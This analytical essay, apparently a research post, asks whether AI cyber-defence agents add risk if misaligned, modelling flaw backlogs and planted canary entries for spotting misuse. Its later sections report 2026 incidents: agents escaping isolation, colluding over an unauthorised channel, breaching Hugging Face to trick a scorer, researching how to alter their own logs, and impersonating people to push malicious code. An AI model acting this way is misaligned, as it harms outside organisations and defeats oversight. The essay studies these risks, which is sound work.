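| General attack skill | Little, unless its developer trains it on attacks | A good deal, if it is a capable general model |
| Situational knowledge | The server's layout, open flaws, monitoring and planned responses | Almost none |
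| Access | Accounts, permissions, perhaps control of the alarms | None |

It is unclear whether defensive work makes a model's aims better or worse. A badly designed job could still encourage misbehaviour, for example if a hospital rated its guard by how few break-ins the guard reported.

A model's general attack skill doesn't depend on the job it is given. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on hacking challenges and simulated networks, without giving it anything to defend. According to Anthropic, it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks. If a hospital used such a model only to install patches, the model on its server would still have the same attack skill.

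Situational knowledge does come from the job. But a language model doesn't normally remember anything from one task to the next, so most of this knowledge is in files, such as maps of the network, lists of flaws and the guard's own notes. The hospital can decide which of these files the guard may open, so situational knowledge is much easier to take away than attack skill. Nobody has yet clearly managed to remove attack skill from a capable model without making it worse at defence.

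Access may add the most to the danger of a misaligned defender. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The model presumably had to see information about the bank's payments to do this. If a bank also let a model approve or block payments, a misaligned model could do a lot of damage without any attack knowledge.

### How many open flaws a defender knows about

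A defender that finds flaws faster than anyone repairs them builds up a list of ways to break in. If the defender confirms *r* flaws a week and the average repair takes *T* weeks, the number of flaws on the list at any time is

*B* = *r* × *T*.

A defender that gets better at finding flaws also has more of them to misuse, unless repairs speed up too. Suppose an AI agent at a large software supplier confirms 50 flaws a week and the average repair takes 12 weeks (both numbers are invented). The agent would then know of 50 × 12 = 600 unrepaired flaws. A more skilled agent that confirmed 100 a week would know of 1,200.

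The formula depends on repairs keeping pace with discoveries, which they have not done in Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's May figures for open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
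| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +532 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic and its partners reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the list of unpatched flaws grew by about 126 a week. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the list even if nobody reported another flaw.

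In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. If that average held for all flaws, only about 300 would be open at this rate of reporting. But it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would tend to be the ones that took less time.

The figure of 4,458 could be too high. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some will be false alarms. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined 34 published reports about curl in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed nine. If only six in 25 of Anthropic's unchecked reports were real, about 2,000 reported flaws would still be open. That share is probably too low, because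 curl's programmers had already removed most of the easy flaws.

It could also be too low. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the models' findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through those firms. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that maintainers won't fix, and maintainers may have heard about others directly. The rest are flaws that Anthropic and its partners know about but the maintainers don't.

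Outsiders have had trouble checking all this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed fishy. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, about a third of the dashboard's total. By either count, most of the flaws are still open.

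A defender that repairs its own code can do much better. Anthropic reports that companies using Claude Opus 4.7 to scan their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. The hospital is worse off than either group because it can't patch its record software itself.

The Glasswing list shows how many weak points a good search can find in half a year and how slowly they get fixed, although no single defender on a live server has that list.

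### Whether the knowledge expires

The agent's list of flaws stays useful even though, as someone who doubts premise 3 could point out, knowledge of a flaw is useless once the flaw is fixed. At the invented supplier, programmers fix 50 flaws a week and the agent adds 50 new ones to the list, so a misaligned agent always has about 600 to choose from.

Expiry matters more if the agent copies the list and then loses its access. Suppose every open flaw has the same chance of being repaired in any week, and the average repair takes 12 weeks. The share still open after *t* weeks is

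*e*^(−*t*/12).

About 221 of the 600 flaws remain after 12 weeks and about eight after a year, which is still enough for someone who needs only one. At the pace of repairs in Glasswing, 94% of the flaws on a copied list would still be unrepaired after 12 weeks.

In these figures, a flaw also counts as gone once its supplier releases a patch, though Anthropic notes that users may not have widely installed the patches it counts. Some situational knowledge has nothing to do with flaws. If the hospital's staff can't switch off the server during surgery, an intruder can use that fact for as long as the hospital performs surgery.

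### Whether the model could find the flaws again

Another reason to doubt premise 3 is that a model skilled enough to find a flaw could find it again without the list. Glasswing offers some evidence for this. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. If that definition holds, the 1,670 duplicates VulnCheck counted in the November ledger, nearly a quarter of its 7,349 entries, repeat something Anthropic's models had also reported elsewhere. VulnCheck interpreted the increase from two duplicates in September differently, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. The models may have found some of the duplicates twice in a single search, so the count doesn't give a rate at which a later search would find the same flaws.

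Whether the model could find the *same* flaw is also not quite what matters, since any flaw that lets it in will do. Suppose a misaligned agent has time to search only briefly and finds each open flaw with a probability of 1%. If its chances are independent and the system has 600 open flaws, the probability that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998.

A list of open flaws would add almost nothing. If the system has only six open flaws, the probability falls to about 0.06, and a list of those six would help much more. A list is therefore most useful to an attacker when the system is well defended. It is also more useful to an agent with little skill of its own, such as a guard that developers have deliberately kept from learning to attack.

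The argument fails for most other situational knowledge. A model can study a program's code in private, but to learn what the hospital monitors, an outside model would have to probe the live server, and staff might notice. A model guarding the hospital can read that information in a file.

Even a complete list of vulnerabilities may be less dangerous than its length suggests. VulnCheck has found evidence that attackers used two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring about criminals, who mostly learn of such flaws when everyone else does, but less so about a misaligned agent, which would know about them before they were patched.

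### Whether knowledge is harmless without access

Knowledge of a flaw does no harm if the agent can't reach the flawed system. This is the strongest of the three replies and a good reason to separate the model that finds flaws from the one that guards the server. Claude Security, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), makes this separation possible. If the hospital's supplier bought a scan, Mythos 5 would have the program's code but no account on any hospital's server.

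The reply is much weaker for a guard, which needs access to do its job. It also depends on an agent's access staying fixed at what people gave it. An agent with enough attack skill can get more, and in 2026 several did.

### What AI agents did during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could develop exploits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face.

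Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

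Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were trying to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway, not acting out of simple hostility. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

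The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, partly because they were inclined to help the others. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

This is the best evidence for premise 3 so far, even though none of the agents was defending anything. Their disposition was fairly ordinary, since many AI models try to cheat on tests. A cheating model without attack skill might have submitted a false answer, which would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. These agents could break into computers, so their cheating affected another company. Their attack skill raised both *s* and *H* in the formula.

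The incident also closely resembles the example of a guard that hides break-ins to improve its rating, because in both cases the AI has a reason to deceive whoever measures its performance. Some of the agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. A guard with that skill and control over the hospital's logs could hide a great deal.

As a precaution, the hospital might divide its list of 600 flaws among 20 agents so that none knew about more than 30. That wouldn't help if the agents could pool what they knew, as the agents at OpenAI did.

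The agents did not use knowledge gained from guarding Hugging Face to get into it, so the incident provides little evidence about situational knowledge. If anything, it supports the reply that a capable attacker can manage without such knowledge. The investigators did not assess whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

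CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, a hospital using a public product would have some protection that the test lacked. But detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it, and approved defenders often use models with reduced safeguards.

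Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests. According to the Anadolu Agency, the tests were misconfigured. Agents can evidently gain access through people's mistakes as well as their own skill. The models were being tested on attack, so the results don't show how often a model would do the same while defending a system.

Unlike the company disclosures, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. It describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs.

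| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several attempts came close to succeeding.

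The 9 runs out of 43 don't mean that Mythos 5 has a 21% chance of misbehaving. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. Some instructions wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't finish the task without going beyond its limits, although other agents with correct instructions acted the same way. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and can't yet say to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test.

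AISI also stresses that no agent escaped from its test environment, since the internet connection was deliberate. The incident is therefore mainly evidence about the agents' disposition. They had access and attack skill because the test required both, and in most runs they didn't misuse them. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably because a genie grants a wish by means the wisher would never have chosen. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

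In September AISI published results from a safer test, in which everything was simulated. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack went through a software supplier to reach targets outside the task. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's misuse filters.

The test counted completed attacks, which depend on *p* × *s*, so its results don't establish that Astra has worse aims than Sol. Sol might have tried in 7% of runs and nearly always succeeded, or tried in 30% and usually failed, and the percentages alone can't show which. In the second case, the two models could have much the same disposition, and most of the difference would come from Astra's greater skill. That would support premise 3, since the same inclination would lead to more completed attacks in the more skilled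 model.

A result from November suggests that a model can become more skilled at attack without becoming more inclined to misuse that skill. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports Anthropic's claim that the new model is better at finding flaws but less inclined to break out of its test environment. A more skilled model should find escaping easier, so fewer escapes probably mean that it tried less often. However, Anthropic ran these controlled tests itself, and the model might have behaved better than it would elsewhere if it recognised that it was being tested.

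### What defensive deployments could show

All the incidents happened while agents were trying to complete attack tasks, often with some safeguards off. A defending agent is instructed to protect a system, so it has less reason to attack anything. But it also runs for much longer than a test, and staff who trust it may check it less carefully. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

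AI models have been doing defensive work on a large scale since at least April 2026, so it should be possible to get better evidence. Anthropic's dashboard counts flaws and patches, but not how often the models went beyond their instructions while looking for flaws. If companies published that number along with the total number of runs, as AISI did, outsiders could compare defensive work with attack tests.

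Such a comparison needs a lot of data if misbehaviour is rare. If guards worked 3,000 weeks in total without an unsanctioned action, the true rate would probably be below one per 1,000 weeks, at the usual 95% confidence level. Sixty hospitals with one guard each would take almost a year to reach that total. They would also need a reliable way to detect misbehaviour, since a guard that hides its actions would otherwise appear to have a perfect record.

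The hospitals could detect misuse by planting false entries in the list of open flaws. An entry might describe a way into a server that holds only invented patient records and that no one has reason to visit. If no one but the guard had seen the entry, an attempt to use it would be strong evidence of misuse. The hospitals could show the full list to a random half of their guards and let the others see one flaw at a time as they repaired it. All the guards would get at least one false entry. If guards with the full list misbehaved no more often and did no more damage, it would be hard to argue that the list made them more dangerous. But if misbehaviour were very rare, even several hundred hospitals might be too few to reveal a difference.

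Investigators could learn more from each case by asking what the guard used. If it copied records under its own account, it needed only access, and the remedy would be to give guards fewer permissions. If it got in through an unrepaired flaw on its list, the hospital should have kept the list from it. If it found a new flaw and used it to enter another hospital's server, it relied on general attack skill, which it would probably have had whatever job the hospital gave it.
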